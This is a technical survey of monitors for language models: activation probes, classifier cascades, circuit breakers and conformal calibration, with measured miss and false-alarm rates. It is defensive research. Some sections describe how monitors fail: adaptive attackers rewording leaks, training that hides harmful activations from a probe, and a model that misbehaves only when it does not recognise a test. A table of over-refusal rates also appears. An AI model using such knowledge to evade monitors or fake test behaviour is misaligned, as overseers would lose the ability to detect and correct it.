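final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score.

The first threshold can be low because a first-stage alarm only leads to a second check. Suppose the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, and the second stage then flags 90% of the harmful and 2% of the harmless exchanges it receives. The cascade catches 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%, of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, of the harmless ones. The second stage only checks exchanges that the probe escalates, so the cascade misses every harmful exchange that the probe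 misses at the first threshold.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the cascade would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in every hundred escalated. The cascade needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version in which a large classifier read every exchange.

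In Google's cascade, the probe approves prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and leaves the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, although the error bars overlap, and cost about a fiftieth as much. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model was enough to improve on the probe alone. Unlike Anthropic's first stage, Google's probe can make the final decision to flag a prompt, so the language model never checks the probe's most confident false alarms.

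A second stage helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe and a text classifier worked better than either alone. They chose the mixing weights on the test set, so the measured gain is somewhat optimistic, but equal weights did nearly as well.

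Anthropic had arrived at the idea earlier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to monitor its own models during internal use. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders. According to SecurityWeek, the probes inspect every token the model samples. Makelov and colleagues published a design for OpenAI's probes in November 2026, and Alfano and colleagues classify it as a small neural network followed by attention pooling with a decay.

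### What the detection rates average over

Iris detects 93.1% of harmful chunks at the 5% setting, compared with 72.7% for the text monitor, Kimi K3. These averages cover 25,004 chunks from 2,828 harmful conversations, so long attacks count for more than short ones. The difference nearly disappears at the level of whole conversations, where Iris raises at least one alarm in 94.1% and Kimi K3 in 92.6%. Iris's advantage is mainly that it shows which part of a conversation is harmful, which helps an operator who wants to stop one reply without ending the session.

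An operator who wants to prevent harm also needs to know when the first alarm comes. Alfano and colleagues report this for all 2,828 harmful conversations:

| First alarm | Conversations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| within it | 1,586 | 56% |
| after it | 795 | 28% |
| never | 168 | 6% |

In 34% of harmful conversations, the first harmful chunk passed without an alarm, even though Iris missed only 6.9% of harmful chunks overall. Some later alarms may still have come in time, because the first harmful chunk can be a request that the assistant has not yet acted on. But a single email violates a rule like Property B, so an alarm on the second email comes too late to prevent the violation.

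Detection rates also depend on the threshold. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless conversations instead of 5%, Iris detected 65.0% of harmful chunks and 80.2% of harmful conversations.

The delay in these cases comes from the probe's classifications, not the server. In Reflection AI's tests, the server released each token only after its score had arrived. With 64 simultaneous users, this reduced the model's output by 0.6% when the probe had its own GPU and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model. Iris therefore comes fairly close to meeting the timing requirement for a sound monitor, but it lacks a proven bound on the error of its map from activations to "harmful". The variation in false-alarm rates between sources suggests how far a measured rate can be from such a bound.

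The Gemini results cover only requests and vary just as much. The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash on different kinds of prompt, excluding disguised attacks.

| Prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary coding requests | flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| harmless questions about cybersecurity | flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| harmless conversations about cybersecurity | flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
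| short attacks | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| long attacks | missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| conversations that slowly become an attack | missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe did worst where the harm developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Neither method was better on every kind of prompt, and the same was true of the other probes that Kramár and colleagues tested. Each rate is an average over one kind of prompt, and the differences between the rows show how much the error depends on which prompts arrive. For a guarantee, Google would need a proof that covers every prompt that can reach the model. A probe that reads only requests can flag a request before the model writes anything, but it cannot react to a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request.

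Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system would have refused. Cunningham and colleagues do not report labels for that traffic, so the figure is neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. Some of the refused queries were probably harmful, and the number of harmful queries that passed is unknown. The figure does set an upper limit on how often the system would have refused harmless queries in that month. That limit, one query in 2,000, is low enough for a commercial service.

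Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe's detection on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with people trying to get help with weapons. A language model graded each reply against a list of criteria. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. They counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the reply, even after most of the harmful content, and they acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed.

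The system also has no specification written in terms of stated predicates. Its labels ultimately come from models that interpret written rules, and no formula determines which exchanges break those rules. If the probe and the classifier score an unusual chemistry question differently, the system can combine their scores, but there may be no defined answer to check the combined score against.

### How a circuit breaker changes the model

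A probe monitors a model's activations without changing the model. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues instead trained the model so that activations linked to harmful output no longer lead to that output.

The training uses two collections of text. One contains harmful replies. The other contains ordinary conversations, along with examples of refusals that the model should keep. The developer freezes a copy of the original model and trains a modified version, comparing the activations of the two on the same text at a few chosen layers. Let h be the original activation vector at a token and h′ the modified model's vector at the same token. The loss has two parts:

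- for harmful text, the rerouting loss max(0, cos(h, h′)),
- for harmless text, the retain loss ‖h − h′‖.

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The rerouting loss therefore pushes the modified model's activations away from the original ones until the angle between them is at least 90 degrees. The retain loss is the distance between the two vectors on harmless text, so minimizing it keeps the modified model close to the original there.

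Suppose the original model's activation on a harmful sentence is (3, 4). At the start of training, the modified model produces the same vector, so the rerouting loss is 1. If training changes the modified model's vector to (4, −3), its cosine with the original is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, and the loss is 0. On a harmless sentence, if the original vector is (1, 2) and the modified one is (1.3, 2.4), the retain loss is 0.5, and training pulls the modified vector back toward the original.

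Zou and colleagues change the balance between the two parts as training proceeds. At step t of T, the total is

L = α (1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + α (t/2T) · retain loss,

where α is a constant. Training starts with rerouting alone, and by the end the two parts have equal weight.

Ordinary safety training teaches the model to produce a particular kind of refusal, but the rerouting loss does not specify what the model should write after its activations change direction. The later layers receive a vector unlike those they normally use to continue a harmful reply, and the text often breaks down into repeated or meaningless words. Zou and colleagues argued that rerouting should depend less on a request's wording, because it acts on the activations that accompany the harmful reply.

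### The cost to harmless requests

Any method that disrupts harmful replies may also damage harmless ones. *RAS* cites two tests for this, XSTest and OR-Bench, which are collections of harmless requests that look risky. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) compares how often models wrongly refuse requests after different kinds of safety training. It proposes a method that competes with circuit breakers, so its comparison is unlikely to be biased in their favor.

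| Base model | Refusal training | Circuit breaker | The paper's own method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.5% | 16.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.0% | 17.0% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0% | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Circuit breakers caused fewer needless refusals than refusal training on all three models, and the fewest of the three methods on the two Llama models. These rates are averages over a set of test requests. A language model classified each reply as a direct answer, an indirect answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Circuit breakers typically fail by producing meaningless replies, which fit none of these categories. If the language model classified some of those replies as answers, the rates for circuit breakers understate the harm to users.

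### Why a circuit breaker is not a monitor

A monitor in the formal sense returns verdicts on a stated property and leaves the system's possible runs unchanged. A circuit breaker replaces one model with another, which changes which runs are likely, and it has no stated property and returns no verdict.

Suppose a developer trains a circuit breaker for Property B, using emails that leak salary lists as the harmful text. The assistant later starts an email to a supplier, and the text turns into nonsense. The operator cannot tell whether the email was about to reveal a salary or the model failed for some other reason. If the next email reads normally, that does not establish that it complies with the property either. The training loss is computed from examples that someone chose with the words "confidential" and "unapproved" in mind, but the words themselves do not appear in it.

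A circuit breaker therefore lacks a specification, the first requirement for a sound monitor, and it issues no verdicts that could be checked for correctness. It is not a gate either, because Ray's definitions compare the actions an agent proposes with those that take effect, and a circuit breaker acts while the model is still forming the proposal. Its two losses resemble the two aims of a gate, since rerouting is meant to prevent violations and the retain loss is meant to leave harmless behaviour alone. However, a low training loss on two collections of text does not establish soundness or transparency, which must hold for every run.

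A developer can instead test the claim that the modified model produces harmful output in a certain share of cases from a stated population and performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks. The second part of this claim compares two models on the same inputs, so no single run of the modified model can confirm or refute it.

An operator can use both probes and circuit breakers. The operator could attach a probe to the modified model, but would have to retrain and recalibrate it, because a probe fitted to the original activations may not work on rerouted ones. The operator could also run the original model on the same text and raise an alarm whenever the cosine similarity between the two models' activations falls below a threshold. That would be a monitor with measurable miss and false-alarm rates, but it would require a second large model to process every conversation.

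## Statistical guarantees for a fallible monitor

The miss rates of Iris and the Gemini probe come from test cases, but an operator needs to know how many violations the probe will miss next month. When a classifier decides whether a text is confidential, no proof guarantees that each verdict is correct. Statistics can still bound how often the classifier errs if the new cases resemble the old ones in a precise sense.

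### The fewest false alarms at a given miss rate

Suppose a probe for Property B (no confidential text goes to an unapproved recipient) scores each email sent to an unapproved recipient as low, medium or high.

| Score | Share of confidential emails | Share of harmless emails | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| medium | 15% | 25% | 0.6 |
| low | 5% | 70% | 0.07 |

For each score, divide the share of confidential emails that receive it by the share of harmless emails that do. Blocking scores in order of this ratio, highest first, reaches a given miss rate while blocking the fewest harmless emails. A gate that blocks only high scores misses 20% of the confidential emails and blocks 5% of the harmless ones. If it also blocks medium scores, it misses 5% of the confidential emails and blocks 30% of the harmless ones. To miss exactly 10%, it blocks every high score and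 a random two thirds of the medium ones, which blocks 21.7% of the harmless emails.

Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no rule based on the same information does better than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The lowest possible false-alarm rates at each miss rate form the Neyman–Pearson frontier. Ray applies this result to gates and concludes that no combination of judges and no surrounding software can beat the frontier without new information. In the example, 5% of confidential emails look like the most ordinary harmless ones, so a gate would have to block everything to miss nothing.

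For the best possible rule, new information can improve the frontier and can never worsen it, because the rule can ignore what it does not need. A particular judge with a fixed prompt may still do worse when it receives a longer context.

The frontier describes a single decision and assumes that blocking does not affect what the agent proposes, which is often untrue of agents. It also assumes that the shares are known, as they are in the table, but an operator has only a sample.

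### Calibrating on known violations

Conformal risk control is a way to set a threshold from a sample so that the expected miss rate on new violations stays below a target. For a gate, it works as follows:

1. Collect n known violations and score each one with the monitor.
2. Choose a target α and compute k = (n + 1)α, rounded down.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores. If k is 0, block everything.
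4. Block every new action that scores at or above the threshold.

With 19 known violations and a target of 10%, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest score. If a new violation is of the same kind as these 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 scores. It passes the gate only if its score is one of the two lowest, which has a 2/20, or 10%, chance. Ties can only reduce this chance, because the gate also blocks scores equal to the threshold.

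The proof does not depend on how good the probe is. A probe that scores at random gets the same bound on misses, but its gate blocks about 90% of harmless actions.

The sample size limits how strict the target can be. For k to be at least 1, the target α must be at least 1/(n + 1). With 19 violations, the strictest target is 5%, and the method can meet a stricter one only by blocking everything.

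*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) covers other kinds of loss too. For a loss between 0 and 1, the operator picks the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 treats the new case as if it had the worst possible loss. The loss must also never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The paper constructs examples that break this condition and have an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. Misses on a fixed set of actions satisfy the condition, because lowering the threshold never lets through an action the gate blocked before. The damage done over a whole run may break it if a refusal leads the agent to a new violation. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) weakens the condition to a form of stability, which roughly means that leaving out one case hardly changes the loss at the chosen setting.

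### Exchangeability

Here, "of the same kind" means exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines cases as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If someone shuffled the 19 old violations together with the new one, nothing about the scores would indicate which was new. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Leaks that a company's staff wrote for calibration are not exchangeable with later leaks caused by planted instructions, and an attacker can break exchangeability on purpose.

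The guarantee can also fail without an attacker. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) warns that calibration data may no longer represent an agent after its tools, retrieval system or users change. Gao found a mismatch within a single benchmark. A threshold calibrated on 100 harmless cases from AgentDojo should have kept the false-alarm rate below 8.9%, with 95% confidence. On 75 new cases, with different tasks but the same model, code and threshold, the monitor raised 14 false alarms, a rate of 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%.

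Some methods avoid assuming exchangeability by adjusting the threshold during operation. According to *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), these methods bound only the long-run average error, so later months with few errors can offset a month with many. The paper's own method aims for a bound that holds at every moment of a deployment. However, it is meant for models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, and a program can rarely check whether a text is confidential.

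### What "marginal" leaves out

The conformal guarantee is marginal, which means, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, that it holds on average over both the new case and the calibration data. Different calibration samples would give different thresholds, and the one an operator has may perform worse than the average.

Suppose many operators each calibrate on 19 violations with a target miss rate of 5%, so each sets the threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores. Their miss rates average 5%. An operator's miss rate exceeds 10% if none of the 19 scores falls in the lowest tenth of all violations' scores, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. About one operator in seven therefore has a monitor that misses violations at more than twice the target rate, and operators cannot tell from their calibration data whether theirs is one of them.

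A stronger guarantee limits this kind of bad luck. It keeps the miss rate of the chosen threshold below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this form for language models that act as guardrails. It requires independent draws from one population, since exchangeability alone is not enough. Gao gives the smallest sample for which any threshold qualifies:

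n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Guaranteeing a 5% rate with 95% confidence takes 59 cases instead of 19. Gao applied the formula to false alarms, but it works the same way for misses. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases on a benchmark of browser tasks, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao counts this as abstention, not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

The average also hides differences between groups. In Gao's AgentDojo test at the 5% setting, a monitor that read only text had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The monitor raised only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks, so the 14.3% figure is very rough.

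Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* how bad this can get for misses. They examined the individual fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and body of an email, and counted a violation when planted text changed a field against the user's intent and the gate let the change through. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the total. If all violations fall in those fields, a 1% limit across all fields permits a rate of about 8% (1%/0.12) in the fields where violations matter most. On one benchmark, a gate had an overall violation rate of 2.9%, within its 10% limit, yet let through every attacked field of this kind.

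They address this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of field, which requires enough examples of each kind. They had 145 to 531 destination fields for calibration, depending on the model, which was enough for a 1% limit. They had at most 22 fields for passwords and other credentials, so they had to pool these with other high-risk fields. An operator could similarly make Property B's guarantee specific to each department or document type, but would need examples of violations from every group. No finite sample is enough to extend the guarantee to each individual email.

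### Fifty steps instead of one

An agent that takes many steps has many chances to violate a rule. Ray's calibration theorem accounts for this with a union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their chances. To keep the chance of an unsafe episode below δ over H steps, the operator calibrates the miss rate per step to δ/H. If δ is 5% and H is 50, the miss rate per step is 0.1%. With n known violations, 1/(n + 1) must be at most 0.001, so the operator needs at least 999 of them. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so one unusual or mislabelled example can determine how much the gate blocks. The version of the guarantee with 95% confidence needs 2,995 known violations.

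The union bound does not require the errors to be independent. It can be nearly exact, as in Ray's simulation of 20-step episodes, where a 5% target led to 4.86% unsafe episodes. It is wasteful when violations are rare. If each step is a violation with probability q and the monitor misses a share β of violations, all independently, the chance of an unsafe episode is

1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ.

With q = 2%, β = 5% and H = 50, this is 4.9%, so a miss rate of 5% would be enough. But the operator would have to know q, and the independence assumption would have to hold.

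Ray instead calibrates on whole episodes. Each recorded episode gets the score of its lowest-scoring violating step, because that step is the most likely to pass. If three violating steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the episode's score is 0.4, and any threshold above 0.4 makes the episode unsafe. The operator then applies the procedure for single actions to these episode scores. A 5% target requires 19 episodes, whatever their length.

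Whole-episode calibration reduces labelling less than the comparison of 19 with 999 suggests, because someone still has to find every violation in 19 episodes of 50 steps, which means labelling up to 950 steps. If every step were a violation, the threshold would be the lowest of 950 scores, about as strict as before. Whole-episode calibration permits a higher threshold mainly when each episode has few violations or violations with similar scores.

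The choice of calibration episodes also matters. Suppose an operator calibrates on 19 ordinary episodes, none with a violation. An episode without violations cannot become unsafe, so the method returns a threshold that blocks nothing. The guarantee still holds, because among 20 exchangeable episodes, the chance that the last is the only one with a violation is at most 5%. An operator who wants protection when the agent misbehaves should calibrate only on episodes that contain violations.

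Episodes must be exchangeable, but the steps within an episode need not be. This suits agents, because each step depends on the ones before it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that, because of this dependence, good calibration at each step does not ensure good calibration over the whole run. Hoxha and colleagues distinguish a guarantee that holds at all times in an episode from one that holds at a randomly chosen time. A monitor that is wrong at exactly one step in every 50-step episode has a 98% chance of being right at a randomly chosen step, but it gets no episode entirely right.

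The same method controls false alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) calibrates a probe for robots on the highest score in each successful episode. The chance of any false alarm in a new successful episode is then at most α. This avoids the compounding in Gao's earlier calculation, where a 5% rate per step became 40% over ten steps.

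### Catching all ten or one of ten

Iris missed 6.9% of harmful chunks. If an attack consists of ten violating steps and a monitor misses each with probability 6.9%, independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.931¹⁰ ≈ 51%.

The chance that all ten pass is 0.069¹⁰, or about one in 400 billion. The monitor is therefore almost certain to detect the attack, even though it can't reliably stop every step. Detection is enough for an operator who wants to suspend an account afterwards, but not for Property B, which a single email violates.

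The tiny second figure depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor's errors are independent. Iris raised no alarm in 6% of harmful conversations. Some of these were probably short, but a monitor that misclassifies one step of an attack is also likely to misclassify the next step if it is similar.

If the gate ends the run at its first alarm, instead of blocking a single step and letting the agent continue, the chance that any violation passes falls from 51% to 6.9%. This is because a violation can then pass only if the gate misses the first one. However, a single false alarm will also end a harmless task.

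### Ray's calibration experiment

In July 2026, Ray tested the practical downside of calibration with 23 language models as judges. Each judge scored the risk of 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were user tasks, treated as harmless, and 35 were the goals of planted attacks, treated as violations. Ray split the cases in half 500 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. At a 5% target, every judge had to block everything.

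The small sample fully explains this result. Half of 35 is 17 or 18 violations, which makes the strictest possible targets 5.6% and 5.3% respectively, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything at 5%. Ray's results on a separate collection of 60 tool calls confirm this, since a judge with an AUROC of 0.998 also blocked everything at that target.

At a 10% target, the threshold is the lowest of the 17 or 18 scores. With that threshold, Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, blocked 78% of harmless cases (confidence interval 66% to 90%). It missed 1.0% of violations, far fewer than the target allows. Ties are a likely reason, because the judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100 and the gate blocks any score equal to the threshold.

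Ray's other test sets help separate the effect of the sample from the effect of the judge. InjecAgent is another benchmark of planted instructions, and AgentHarm contains openly harmful tasks. All rows have a 10% target.

| Test set | Violations | Judge | AUROC | Missed | Harmless cases blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 35 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 1% | 78% |
| InjecAgent | 62 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.92 | 7% | 56% |
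| AgentHarm | 176 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.88 | 8% | 42% |
| 60 tool calls | under 60 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 6% | 3% |
| 60 tool calls | under 60 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.53 | 0% | 100% |

Gemma blocked less on the larger sets, but 42% is still far too much for an assistant people use for work. On the small set of tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B blocked only 3%. So at 10%, sample size is only part of the explanation, and the judge's ability to separate violations from harmless cases probably matters more. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ in difficulty and InjecAgent has only 17 harmless cases.

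The AgentDojo judges also read instructions without their source, so they could not distinguish a user's request to transfer money from a planted one. Ray tested the effect of context with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, so a judge that reads only the call cannot distinguish them. With the source visible, a 7-billion-parameter judge ranked 96.7% of the pairs correctly, counting ties as half, while a 3-billion-parameter judge ranked 56.1% correctly. Context can therefore improve the frontier a good deal if the judge can use it.

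These judges read text, but the theorem needs only a score, so an operator could calibrate an activation probe in the same way.

### Probes that defer

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) uses a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict what the model will do, for example whether it will refuse, before it writes anything. The system uses the prediction only when the probe is confident enough, and otherwise lets the model continue. Letting it continue corresponds to the verdict "inconclusive" in runtime verification.

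The target was for 90% of confident predictions to be correct. For refusals of malicious requests, the probe made a confident prediction in 83% of cases and met the target. On two collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, it was confident in 44% and 15% of cases. Predicting whether an answer would follow a required JSON format was harder. The probe deferred on every case from one of three datasets, and its accuracy on the other two fell as low as 84%.

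That shortfall is possible because the threshold rule differs from the standard conformal one. Ashok and May choose the lowest confidence level at which at least 90% of the confident predictions on a validation set are correct. Their rule lacks a finite-sample correction such as the added 1 in conformal risk control. If ten validation predictions qualify and nine are correct, the threshold passes, yet a probe with a true accuracy of 70% would get at least nine right 15% of the time. The guarantee they cite applies to the standard rule, so their 90% is a target, which their probes usually met.

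### Replacing a proof with a cheaper check

Conformal risk control can also reduce the computation needed for an existing formal guarantee by weakening the guarantee. A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every small change to a particular input. One common method, randomised smoothing, runs the classifier many times on noisy copies of the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a test that needs little computation, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. The paper calibrates the test so that, on average, it wrongly approves at most 5% of inputs.

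| Method, on an image classifier | Inputs approved | Runs per certificate | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| randomised smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 | each input |
| cheap test alone | 56.1% | 1 | average |
| cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 779 | average |

The lightweight test had a measured error of 2.29%. It saves a lot of computation, but the new guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average across cases, so the operator no longer knows that any particular approval is correct.

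### Comparison with a formal verdict

A guarantee can cover each case without a formal proof about the classifier, given a bound on the classifier's error. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a method that chooses among several candidate replies to a prompt and caps the estimated risk for that prompt, with a refusal as the fallback. The cap limits the true risk only if the error of the risk scores has a known bound, which a probe for confidential text lacks.

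| Guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| formal gate for Property A | every run | the gate receives every revocation and send |
| cap for each prompt | every prompt | a known bound on the scorer's error |
| threshold with 95% confidence | average over new cases, for 95% of calibration samples | independent draws from one population |
| conformal threshold | average over new cases and calibration samples | exchangeability |

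The gate for Property A (after the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing) needs no calibration set and works equally well for an unusual user or a new kind of task. For Property B, suppose the assistant attempts 40 leaks in a year and the gate independently misses each with probability 5%. On average two leaks get through, and the chance of at least one is 87%. Leaks at this rate are consistent with a 5% guarantee, but even one leak would prove that a gate is not sound.

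Calibration also depends on the labels. If a language model decides which calibration emails are confidential, the 5% bound holds only relative to that model's labels. Property E (the assistant never asserts what it internally represents as false) is harder to calibrate for, because researchers have to use staged violations, such as lies they instructed a model to tell. The bound would extend to spontaneous lies only if they were exchangeable with the staged ones, and there is no known way to check that.

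## How the guarantees change under adaptive attack

An attacker who knows about a monitor can choose cases that the monitor handles badly. This makes no difference to the gate that enforces Property A (after the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing). Ray defines soundness over every strategy for proposing actions, including those that pick each proposal after observing which earlier ones took effect. The attacker can only choose which trace occurs, and the proof covers all traces. To get information out after a revocation, the attacker would have to make the gate misjudge an event, for example by using a route that the developer did not list.

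For Property B (no confidential text goes to an unapproved recipient), conformal calibration bounds the miss rate only for violations that are exchangeable with those used to calibrate the threshold. Suppose the miss rate is 5% and an attacker writes 20 versions of the same leak. If each version independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The probe and threshold haven't changed and the calibration was correct, but the guarantee no longer applies because the attacker's leaks don't come from the population it describes.

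Even without an attacker, a monitor's detection rate depends on the kind of requests it sees. Alfano and colleagues tested Iris on 1,000 isolated harmful requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark. With its thresholds unchanged, Iris caught 78.7% of them, compared with 93.1% of the harmful chunks in its own test set. An attacker can use the kind of request that the monitor catches less often.

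### Three sources of pressure

The pressure on a monitor can come from users, from training or from the model itself.

| Source | What changes | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a user who varies inputs | the text that reaches the model | the model's weights and the probe |
| training that rewards low scores | the model's weights | the probe |
| a model that avoids detection | when and how the model misbehaves | the model's weights and the probe |

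A user controls the text but not how the model turns it into activations. To carry out a disguised request, the model has to work out what the request means, and that meaning may show in the activations however the user phrases it. This is a good reason to hope that activation monitors resist rewording better than text monitors do, but it is not proof. A probe reads only a small part of the activations, and the user may find wording that changes that part.

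Training can change the relation between meaning and activations. Suppose a developer subtracts the probe's score from the model's reward. In the toy model with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, a harmful request produces the activation (1.5, 0.5), which scores 1.5. Training can lower the score by making the model stop the harmful behaviour, or by shifting the activation to (0.5, 1), which scores −1, while the later layers adjust so that the behaviour continues. Both changes lower the score by the same amount, so the score alone does not favour the change the developer wants. A miss rate measured before this training no longer applies after it.

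Alfano and colleagues are interested in using probe scores as a training signal. They leave open whether probes are robust to models that deliberately evade monitoring, particularly when developers optimise against the scores. They also cite research showing that monitors of written reasoning can become less reliable under such optimisation. A developer may create this pressure unintentionally by discarding every training conversation that the probe flags, because the model still trains on the harmful ones that the probe missed.

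A model that avoids detection would undermine calibration in another way. If it misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test, its real violations never enter the calibration set, and the operator has to calibrate on staged ones. Property D forbids this behaviour by requiring the assistant to perform the same whether or not its context suggests that it is being tested, but no single run can establish the behaviour. Alfano and colleagues leave the problem to AI control, the study of safeguards meant to hold even if the model tries to subvert them. Their experiments concern users who misuse a model, so the detection rates are not evidence about a model that hides its own misconduct.

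### Ray's adversarial bound

Ray calculates how much of a calibrated guarantee remains when an attacker can alter the monitor's input. The attacker knows the scoring function and the threshold, and can change the input by up to a fixed amount at every step. These changes don't affect the proposed action or its effects, so any violation still occurs. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that any such change can cause, at any threshold.

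As before, let H be the number of steps in an episode and δ the target for unsafe episodes. The operator calibrates the miss rate per step to δ/H. Under attack it is at most δ/H + η. By the union bound, the chance of an unsafe episode is then at most H times this, so

Pr(unsafe episode) ≤ min(1, δ + Hη).

With δ = 0.05, H = 50 and η = 0.02, meaning the attack lets through two more violations in every hundred, the sum is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. The bound is therefore 1, which is true of any monitor, so the 5% guarantee is lost.

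Episodes can still be safe when the bound is empty. If an episode contains a single violation, the chance of missing it is at most 0.001 + 0.02, or 2.1%. If all 50 steps are violations and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.979⁵⁰, or about 65%. Ray uses a similar construction to show that the loss can grow roughly in proportion to Hη when Hη is small.

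The operator can restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target, δ/H − η, provided that η is below δ/H. In the example, δ/H is 0.001, so an η of 0.02 is twenty times the limit. If η were 0.0004, the new target would be 0.0006 per step, and the operator would need at least 1,666 known violations instead of 999. The condition is much easier to meet for a single decision. With H = 1 and η = 0.02, the operator calibrates to 3% instead of 5% and needs 33 known violations instead of 19.

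Ray measured the effect of one fixed change on 11 language models that judge text. With the threshold held at the middle of the scale, the miss rate rose by 0.2 to 0.6 for eight models, and the results for the other three were consistent with no effect. These judges are not probes, so the figures cannot be applied to activation monitors. Still, the increases for the eight models are hundreds of times larger than the 0.001 that the 50-step guarantee could tolerate.

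An experiment like this can only give a lower bound on η, because another change might do more damage. Restoring the guarantee requires a proven upper bound. Testing can therefore show an operator that a margin is too small, but no number of failed attacks proves that it is large enough.

A user can change the activations a probe reads only by changing the text, which may also change what the assistant does. Only changes that still lead to the violation count towards η in the bound. η could therefore be smaller for a probe than for a text judge, but showing this would require proving a bound over all inputs that still lead to the violation.

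Catching every violation under attack can require blocking many more harmless actions, even when the operator knows exactly what the attacker can do. Suppose that violations normally score at least 40, and that 70% of harmless emails score below 40. A gate with its threshold at 40 blocks every violation and 30% of harmless emails. If an attacker can produce violations with scores as low as 10, and 20% of harmless emails score below 10, the gate has to block the other 80% to catch every violation. Ray proves more generally that if attacked violations can receive every score that harmless actions receive, a gate that relies on the score alone has to block everything to catch every violation.

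### Replays and adaptive tests

Developers often test a new monitor on recordings of earlier attacks. Alfano and colleagues tested the Iris probe on successful attacks against Beam by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adjusts its attempts to the responses it gets. Without the probe, 8.27% of all Shade's attempts succeeded. The rate fell to 0.56% when the researchers replayed the successful attempts and counted those Iris flagged by the end of the reply as blocked. Most of the alarms came before the answer began.

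Shade adapted to Beam's original safeguards and received no feedback from Iris. The recorded attacks were therefore selected for getting past Beam, but not for getting past Iris. An attacker facing both could at least reuse the recorded attacks that Iris missed, and could also look for new ones. The replay shows that Iris detects most attacks by someone who does not know about it, which is useful because many attackers will not know. It does not show how quickly the miss rate would rise if they did.

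The average over attempts also understates the remaining risk. Shade pursued 88 harmful behaviours and succeeded at least once with 77 of them. With the Iris probe, 16 of these still had at least one success that raised no alarm. The probe reduced successful attempts by a factor of about 15, but achievable behaviours by only about 5. The second figure matters more for a persistent attacker who needs one success.

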